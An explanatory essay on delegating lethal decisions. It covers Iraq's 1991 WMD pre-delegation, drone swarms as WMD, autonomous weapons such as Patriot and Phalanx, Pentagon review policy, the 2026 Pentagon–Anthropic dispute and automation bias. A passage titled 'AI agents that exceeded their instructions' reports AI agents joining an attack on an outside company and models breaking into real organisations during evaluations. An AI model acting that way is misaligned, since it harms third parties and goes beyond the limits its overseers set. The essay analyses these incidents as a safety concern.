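Before an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, Iraq loaded missiles and bombs with chemical and biological agents. It hid the biological weapons from UN inspectors until August 1995, when General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days after he left, Iraqi officials admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

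On 18 September 1995, Duelfer asked senior Iraqi ministers and officials why Iraq had not used these weapons in the war. They gave him the impression that Saddam Hussein had expected retaliation to end his regime and probably his life. They added that Iraq had dispersed the loaded weapons and pre-delegated authority to use them if the Americans moved on Baghdad. In their view, this had apparently deterred the United States from doing so.

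The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1998), a summary of a policy forum, gives a different condition. In that account, Saddam intended to fire the missiles at Saudi Arabia, Israel or both if any weapon of mass destruction hit Baghdad. Some Iraqi officials claimed that he had authorized his field commanders to launch, to ensure retaliation even if he was killed or cut off.

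The difference matters because the condition in Duelfer's account would have allowed Iraq to use these weapons first, in response to a conventional advance, while the other allowed only retaliation. Either condition would have been hard to apply. Coalition troops entered southern Iraq, and a missile commander without a working telephone might have mistaken them for the start of an attack on the capital. Coalition aircraft were also bombing Baghdad, so a commander who lost contact would have had to guess whether a conventional or a nuclear bomb had cut the line.

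The evidence that Iraq had loaded weapons is much stronger than the evidence that it pre-delegated authority to use them. Iraq admitted to the warheads after years of denying them, when it had little to gain from inventing them. The pre-delegation claim rests on what officials said more than four years after the war, and Duelfer mentioned no written order in his testimony. The officials had just admitted to deceiving the inspectors, and they had a reason to present the weapons as having saved the regime.

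American wartime intelligence does little to settle whether Saddam had given his commanders standing permission to use chemical or biological weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons* quotes an army log from 20 January 1991, in which "a source of unknown reliability" reported that Saddam had ordered a chemical or biological attack for the next day. Another report a week later said that he had ordered chemical attacks to begin. No such attacks came, and both reports concerned orders from Saddam himself.

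If the officials told the truth, Saddam feared the same loss of contact that had led Eisenhower to pre-delegate nuclear authority. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not yet exist, but Iraq had already broken the Geneva Protocol by using chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. Inspectors learned of records that listed 101,000 chemical munitions as "consumed" in that war. The Iraqi army and air force held such munitions for the battlefield, while a separate unit held the long-range missiles with special warheads. A decision to use the same kind of agent could therefore be tactical in one unit and concern the regime's survival in another.

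The missiles might also have worked badly. Duelfer reports that their warheads had impact fuses, which would have greatly limited their effect. They may have been capable of far less harm than their place in Iraqi strategy suggests.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn considers whether drone swarms count as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). He defines a swarm as drones that communicate and change their behaviour in response to one another, which excludes groups of drones that people steer separately or that follow a fixed programme. He looks at three features that set traditional WMD apart from other weapons: the scale of harm, moral objections and the way they kill.

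On scale, Kallenborn argues that designers can keep adding drones until a swarm passes any threshold for mass harm. On morality, he is concerned that swarms can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. A machine might confuse a rake with a rifle, and even a man with a rifle might be a farmer or a wounded soldier. Since a person could make that judgment for the swarm, he applies the WMD label only to armed swarms that move and choose targets entirely by themselves. He concedes that swarms fail the remaining test, because bombs on drones kill as other bombs do, whereas poison, disease and radiation require special defences such as respirators and vaccines.

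Others have accepted much of this argument. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) finds "a strong case" for it. In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) goes further and argues that a swarm of thousands would be inherently indiscriminate because no operator could follow so many drones. One drone that mistook a school bus for a target could also pass the error on to the rest, which might then attack other buses.

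The harm a swarm can do depends on its size and payload. Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (2020) proposes, as a rule of thumb, a minimum of 1,000 drones, each with the explosive of one M67 hand grenade. An M67 contains about 180 grams, so the swarm would carry about 180 kilograms, roughly as much as one 1,000-pound aircraft bomb. Dividing the explosive among 1,000 separately aimed charges could make it deadlier. But at one death per drone, about 90,000 drones would all have to reach a victim to match the low end of Kallenborn's figures for deaths at Hiroshima. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he calls the amount of harm "highly context dependent", since defenders might shoot the drones down or hang up nets.

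Kallenborn answers that a traditional WMD can also be tiny. In 1978 an assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London with a pellet of ricin, but nobody considers ricin an ordinary weapon. This reply works only if a weapon's type determines whether it is a WMD. The conventions ban ricin weapons by type, regardless of the dose, whereas Kallenborn's case for swarms rests on what a large one could do. Viveros Álvarez accepts that a small swarm might not qualify and that there is no agreed threshold. She also cites a judge's description of nuclear weapons as able to "kill millions" in a single use, far more than Kallenborn's 1,000 drones would kill.

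Basing the WMD label on a swarm's failure to distinguish civilians makes the label even less stable. Kallenborn expects that failure to last only until the technology improves, so a software update could take a swarm out of the category. Even today, a swarm far out at sea might threaten few civilians. Human control also takes a swarm out of the category, since he sees no moral difference between a swarm whose targets are chosen by people and any other long-range munition. A nuclear weapon, however, remains a WMD whoever controls it. A rule that only a head of state may launch a swarm would therefore not fix the fault Kallenborn identifies, because the drones would still choose their own victims after launch.

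The label has legal consequences too. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid states to station nuclear weapons "and other weapons of mass destruction" on the seabed and in orbit, but do not define the term. If some swarms are WMD, these bans cover them. Viveros Álvarez welcomes this and hopes the label's stigma would deter states from building such swarms. Kallenborn also sees a danger, because a state that wanted them might leave a treaty and so escape its ban on nuclear weapons.

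A narrower remedy is to treat swarms as a distinct kind of autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes swarming as "not yet a fully mature class of technology", and recommends that definitions identify it separately because it raises its own legal and ethical concerns. This would allow special rules for swarms without a dispute over whether they resemble atomic bombs.

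### Drawing the line by type or by effect

In early November 2026, 177 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, its disarmament committee, backed a Belarusian resolution to prevent new types of WMD. BelTA's *В ООН принята резолюция Беларуси о предотвращении появления новых видов оружия* (2026), from the Belarusian state news agency, lists China, Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the 20 sponsors. Belarus has promoted such resolutions since 1996, and support has hardly changed in two decades. BelTA's *UN General Assembly adopts Belarusian resolution on prohibition of new WMDs* (2005) reported 180 votes in favour, with the United States against and Israel abstaining. The 2026 vote shows wide agreement that states should prevent new WMD, but it does not settle whether a drone swarm counts as one.

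The two ways of drawing the line give different answers for several weapons.

| | WMD by type? | WMD by possible effect? |
|---|---|---|
| **A nuclear missile aimed at a city** | Yes | Yes |
| **A ricin pellet for one victim** | Yes | No |
| **A radiological device that contaminates a street** | Yes | Probably not |
| **Ten armed autonomous drones in a swarm** | No | No |
| **10,000 such drones with large bombs** | No | Yes, if enough get through |
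| **A hijacked airliner flown into a skyscraper** | No | Possibly |

Defining weapons of mass destruction by type is easier to apply than defining them by effect. Inspectors can look for nerve agent without estimating how many people it might kill, and an officer can know before a war which weapons need special permission. But a list of types gives no reason for including one weapon and leaving out another, and it cannot cover a weapon that nobody has invented yet. A definition by effect provides that reason, but it also includes things that are not weapons, such as a chemical plant that terrorists might blow up.

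A weapon's possible effect is a good reason to examine it, but a rule about who may use a weapon has to identify it beforehand. A rule that reserves lawful decisions for national leaders is clearest if it covers only nuclear weapons. The conventions already forbid the use of chemical and biological weapons at every level of command, and extending the rule to them could suggest that someone senior enough may authorise their use. A rule for swarms would need a limit that parties could check, and Kallenborn acknowledges that a treaty restricting swarms of more than 1,000 drones might lead an adversary to build one of 999.

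## Delegating tactical decisions to machines

A company commander who wants to cover a retreat might order a lieutenant to keep enemy vehicles off a bridge until midnight. Under mission command, the order gives the purpose and the limits, and the lieutenant chooses whether to block the road, mine it or lay an ambush. American officers call the purpose the commander's intent. This intent matters most when the plan fails, because a subordinate who knows the purpose can still serve it when the original task no longer makes sense.

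Suppose the last retreating troops get away at ten o'clock, and the next enemy lorries to reach the bridge carry wounded men under a white flag. The lieutenant should see that the job is done and hold fire. A drone set to attack military lorries on the bridge until midnight would strike them. If the commander ordered an attack on ambulances, the lieutenant would have a duty to refuse and could ask over the radio whether the order was a mistake. The threat of court martial and prison can also deter a lieutenant from firing on the wounded, but it cannot deter a drone.

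A drone also lacks some human faults. It does not panic, avenge a friend or stretch its authority as General LeMay proposed to do. Its mistakes come from its sensors, its software and the instructions people gave it.

A commander who delegates to such a machine therefore has to specify, as limits, everything a lieutenant would have worked out from the mission's purpose. As the list of limits grows, the arrangement becomes less like mission command and more like the detailed orders that Moltke gave up.

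### How commanders limit an autonomous weapon

Commanders can restrict what a weapon attacks, where and for how long, and they can keep the power to stop it. Weapons in service combine these limits differently.

| | Kind of target | Area | Duration | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phalanx gun on automatic** | Fast objects approaching the ship | A few kilometres around the ship | While the crew leaves it on | Yes, within seconds |
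| **Patriot air-defence battery on automatic** | Tracks that its computer classifies as hostile | Tens of kilometres | While the crew leaves it on | Yes, often within a minute or less |
| **Harpy loitering munition** | Radar transmitters | A search area chosen before launch | Until its fuel runs out, after some hours | No, in the original version |
| **Small drone with terminal guidance** | The object that its pilot marked | The last stretch of the flight | Seconds | Only while the radio link works |

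The Phalanx can work with little information because few harmless things fly fast and low towards a warship. In January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used one against a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, shooting it down about a mile from the ship. But the gun can still hit things its crew would want to spare. During the Gulf War in 1991, the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx on automatic when the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that decoys radar-guided missiles. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri without injuring anyone. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still within its range.

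Protecting civilians from the Harpy depends almost entirely on the choice of target. The Harpy homes on signals from air-defence radars, which civilians do not own, so it will rarely target a civilian object. However, it cannot detect what is beside the radar, and an enemy could park a radar next to a hospital. A commander who learned of this after launch could not recall the original Harpy.

An override protects people only if someone has the time and information to use it. A Phalanx crew may have only seconds to act, and its information about the target comes largely from the same radar that guides the gun.

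### Finishing an attack after the link fails

Drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The figure covers all drones, most of which people fly by remote control. It explains why armies want drones but does not measure what autonomy adds.

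Radio jamming is the main reason to add some autonomy to small attack drones. The pilot steers by live video, which often breaks up as the drone descends towards its target, where hills and buildings block the signal and enemy jammers are close. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is still a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the target.

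Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit might then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These wartime estimates do not come from controlled trials, and results vary with the weather, the target and the jamming. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used drones hidden in lorries to attack bombers at Russian air bases. The service later said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to complete their planned routes. Parked bombers suit this method well because they are large and distinctive, and civilians are seldom next to them.

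The pilot's choice of target can become wrong in the last seconds of flight. A soldier may drop his rifle, or an ambulance may stop beside the marked vehicle, and nobody can call off a drone that has lost its link. The risk is small when the interval is short, but it grows if engineers let the drone search again after losing sight of its target, because the software might then choose a different vehicle. The Russian V2U can reportedly find and choose even its first target without a pilot.

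An army can keep a pilot in control of a drone despite jamming. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but if it holds, the pilot keeps control until impact.

### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed, height and path. The crew sit in a windowless cabin and see the results as symbols on a screen. In automatic mode the system fires at a threat unless the crew stop it, while in semi-automatic mode the crew must approve the shot.

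On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery tracked its descent and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, apparently heading for the battery. The battery sent the electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They did, killing the two airmen aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams.

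A British board of inquiry found several causes:

- Programmers had based the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on models from all over the world. Criteria fitted to Iraq's known weapons would have been much narrower.
- The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.
- The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area.
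- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for another identification mode that might have worked.

A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to the analyst Paul Scharre, the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready, intending to wait. The system was on automatic, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

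The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within or near the coverage of some 60 batteries. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. The board found that designers had built the system to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, and that operators had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

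In both shoot-downs, a person was formally able to prevent the deaths. The Patriot crew chose to fire at the Tornado, but their only evidence was the machine's classification and the lack of a reply to their challenge. In automatic mode, the system would have shot down the aircraft slightly sooner. The inquiry's findings also spread the fault among programmers, trainers, planners and maintenance staff.

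### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

American policy puts some of these limits into the design of weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in November 2012, and the department issued a second version in January 2023. The directive applies to weapons with people on board as well as to drones. It sets out what a weapon must do and who has to approve it. Michael Horowitz, who was then responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

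An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask for further instructions. Engineers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it, and test it again after any change that could affect its behaviour. Lawyers review it as they do other weapons.

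Senior officials then review the weapon twice, once before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, nor do certain supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming weapons, so a gun like the Phalanx is normally exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

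The 2023 version grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide projects through the process. Breaking Defense reported that experts thought these additions helped weapon developers and imposed no major new limits. The older version barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from choosing new targets when communications failed.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. The revision also replaced "shall" with "will" in the sentence about human judgment, which weakens the sentence on a legal reading. A Pentagon official attributed the change to house style. A list of weapons that reviewers had refused or changed would test the directive, but the reviews are not public.

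### Pressure to move faster in 2026

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes a passage calling for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would protect troops, allies and civilians if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The 90-day deadline for the update fell in early September, but by the beginning of December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

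Congress may write part of that text into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also require designs that leave commanders and operators with "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". If the bill became law, a future administration could not drop the "human judgment" wording by rewriting a directive, though Human Rights Watch's complaint that the wording is vague would still apply.

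The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which NDTV described in June, says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

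On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin work by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the president can create the command himself, but the commander needs Senate confirmation and some of the planned budget powers may need legislation. The Army's accompanying orders call for faster delivery of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. These plans will send more weapons through the approval review without changing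 its rules, although its standard is already open to interpretation.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Because the directive bans no weapon, a contract that allows the Pentagon "all lawful uses" of a product could permit its use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, had a dispute over this.

According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that all lawful uses be allowed. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company explained the second restriction in a public statement quoted by Built In. It did not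 think current frontier models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and believed that such use would endanger American troops and civilians. The reliability objection could no longer apply if the models improved.

The Pentagon's central argument concerns who may set limits on military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, holds one of the offices that must approve an autonomous weapon before development. He told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Anthropic refused "to do the things that we need them to do". Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a partisan account of the interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also barred battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are much wider than the two in Anthropic's petition. The sides may be describing different versions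 of the terms, or one of them may be misdescribing the offer.

President Trump put the objection more bluntly in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes, accusing a "woke company" of trying to dictate how the military fights. He ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. At the end of February 2026, Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

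The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the second designation two to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person".

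The appeals court's reasoning applies to any company that trains limits into a model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Seventeen former national security officials, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, reply that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

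Both sides have a reasonable point. A commander cannot plan around a weapon that may not carry out an order because of a limit its manufacturer did not disclose. But known limits are a normal part of engineering, and a buyer who finds them unacceptable can choose another supplier. The harder issue is whether the Pentagon should also be able to bar its contractors from using the product in their military work, as the surviving designation allows.

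Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and the government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court, which had not yet decided, would probably take the case. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts under the second statute, while the California injunction blocks the first designation.

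### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

Events in 2026 support Anthropic's doubts about general-purpose models, including its own. In July, a test at OpenAI measured the hacking skills of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company outside the test. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported.

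These cases have little bearing on the software in a Phalanx or a Harpy, which reads a few sensors and can take only one action. It cannot write new programs, obtain passwords or enlist other machines. It usually fails by misclassifying something, as the Patriot did, and engineers can study such errors by testing the software on many tracks and images.

They matter much more for software that plans attacks and directs other systems, such as the network of AI agents that the Pentagon is building. CSIS argues that the software connecting sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system. An agent in that position could exceed its assignment without any drone breaking its own limits, for instance by sending a drone a target that nobody had approved. The incidents are also a reason to prefer physical limits to written ones, since a drone with fuel for 20 minutes will come down when it runs out,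 whatever its software does.

### What delegation gains

Speed is a strong reason for delegating defence against missiles, but it matters less in attack. The attacker usually chooses when to strike, and a commander who has watched a building for a day has time to decide. But some targets appear only briefly, such as a missile launcher that fires and drives away. Supporters of delegation also expect an enemy with faster machines to win engagements against an army that waits for its officers to decide. If both sides accept that reasoning, each will automate because the other might, and a clash could escalate before any leader understood what was happening.

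Evidence from Ukraine strongly supports the second advantage, working without a radio link, at least for the last part of an attack on a target that a person has chosen. There is much less public evidence about drones that search for targets on their own, and reports that a weapon has this ability don't show how often it picks the right target.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might also spare more civilians than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has identified a target with more certainty, and anger or fear will not affect its aim. Better guidance helps a weapon hit the chosen point and may reduce stray damage, even when a person makes every choice. But nobody has published a comparison of how well autonomous weapons and soldiers choose targets under the same battlefield conditions. Admiral Frank Bradley, the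 head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that he could imagine AI determining targets. According to AP, he added that people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered."

### Who is responsible for a machine's mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible for some deaths. If a weapon that learns from experience attacked surrendering soldiers, its programmers could not fairly be blamed, because they could not control what it learned and may have warned that it could behave unexpectedly. The commander would not have chosen that attack, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing.

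Defenders of delegation answer that the commander is responsible for deciding to use the weapon, just as an artillery officer must judge beforehand what the shells are likely to do without being able to see where every fragment lands. This argument works well for a weapon with a narrow task in a small area, where its likely errors are known, but less well as the task becomes more open-ended. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and a commander who honestly relied on a well-tested system may have had neither. The law of command responsibility does not easily solve this problem, because it concerns crimes that subordinates commit, and a machine cannot commit a crime.

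The state remains liable for unlawful attacks by its armed forces, whether a person or a machine selected the target, so Sparrow's gap is mainly in individual blame. Armies could narrow it by deciding in advance who must check what, and recording who did. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, proposes draft procedures of this kind for AI targeting because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. The Tornado inquiry suggests that such procedures matter a great deal. Although a human crew fired the missile, faults were divided among so many people that it would have been hard to single out one person to blame.

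### Dignity and the targeting of people

Another objection would apply even if machines made no mistakes and someone was always held responsible for what they did. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued that a machine that kills people reduces them to data. No human considers whether this person should live, and the victim cannot appeal to anyone's mercy. On this view, the way the decision is made wrongs the victim even when the law would have allowed a soldier to fire.

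Critics reply that people in war are already killed without anyone considering them individually. A gunner shells coordinates on a map, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Soldiers have also killed with contempt and cruelty, which seem worse affronts to dignity than indifference. A defender of Heyns can accept both points and still object to making indifference the normal way of killing. Heyns's argument is strongest against a machine that searches among people and selects which ones to kill. It does not apply to a gun that shoots at missiles, and it barely applies to a drone whose pilot has looked at the target and marked it.

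Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has opposed autonomous weapons that target people, while accepting limited use against objects that are military by nature. Its reasons are partly ethical, in line with Heyns's, and partly legal. A tank is a lawful target by its nature, but whether a person is one depends on what they are doing and intend to do, which can change in a moment. Soldiers stop being lawful targets when they surrender or when a wound puts them out of action. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots after holding up a cardboard sign. The operators could read the sign on their screens, but software looking for the outline of a soldier might have missed it.

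One reply is that a commander could use such weapons only where no civilians are present, such as a fortified border strip. That would reduce mistakes about civilians, but soldiers can surrender anywhere. Another is that the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is less clear than it seems, since a drone that destroys a tank usually kills its crew, who may have been trying to surrender. The Red Cross's rule would not prevent those deaths, but it would keep machines from having to judge individual people. It would restrict armies little in missile defence, where the case for speed is strongest. It would mainly restrict attacks on infantry, who are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine. In such attacks, an army that followed the rule would need a person to choose each human target before the link failed.

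## Where tactical and nuclear systems overlap

A government that reserves nuclear decisions for its leader but lets machines make tactical ones must be able to keep the two separate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan points out that states can fairly easily forbid a machine to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired general who opposed an automatic launch system when he ran the Pentagon's AI centre, worries more about AI in ordinary military systems. These systems can change what a leader knows, use the same networks or missiles as the nuclear forces, or threaten the other side's nuclear forces.

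### What the leader sees

A leader who orders a strike in response to a warning that only software has assessed is formally in the loop but cannot check the warning. Lin points out that when states promise to keep a human in the loop, it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data.

Experts disagree about how close any state is to handing such work to AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were "racing" to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, may be counting planning and data-sorting tools that Shanahan would leave out. Much of the work is secret, so outsiders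 cannot settle the question.

AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3. Suppose an image-recognition program misidentifies decoys on a road as missile launchers. An analyst adds the count to an intelligence summary and notes that it may be wrong, but a language model shortens the summary and omits the caveat. The president then reads that an enemy has moved its missiles out of their bases. Shanahan warns that leaders in this position may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

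Attackers could also cause such errors deliberately. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, explain that an attacker can craft an input that a machine-learning model will reliably misclassify. Engineers guard the core computers of NC3 closely, but satellites that relay images, or simulators that planners use to test strategies, may get less protection. Avin and Amadae concede that it is hard to trace a path from one such compromised system to an unauthorised launch. False information in a leader's briefing is a more likely result.

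### Automation bias and the opposite mistake

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because a machine gave it. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept this.

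*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in International Studies Quarterly in 2024) tested how people use such advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, which they could tell from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

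After most answers, the participants received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, and randomised whether its advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Participants who got every practice aircraft right switched on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more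 than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

Switching can also be reasonable rather than a sign of bias. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than a coin toss, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an extensively tested algorithm. The 23 per cent also includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one.

In their follow-up, Kahn and colleagues examined good and bad advice separately. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to it, against 18 per cent for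 the comparison group. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

The study probably overstates how often people rejected correct AI advice. It reports that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make this aversion far more common than automation bias. The researchers counted 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and keeping that answer is not aversion.

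The cadets' results suggest, but do not prove, that military training can reduce automation bias. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became popular, and the cadets were better at identifying the aircraft to begin with. Neither experiment tested generals or presidents, who would be judging a rare event with far more at stake. Reliable software may also make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People might therefore be least likely to question an error by a warning system that had worked perfectly for ten years.

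### Shared networks

Under a plan called Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon wants to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services so that, for example, a satellite can pass a target to a ship within seconds. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022) lists integrating nuclear command and communications with the new network as the fourth of five lines of work. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon has since extended the plan to key allies, and that AI is central to the part that interprets incoming information.

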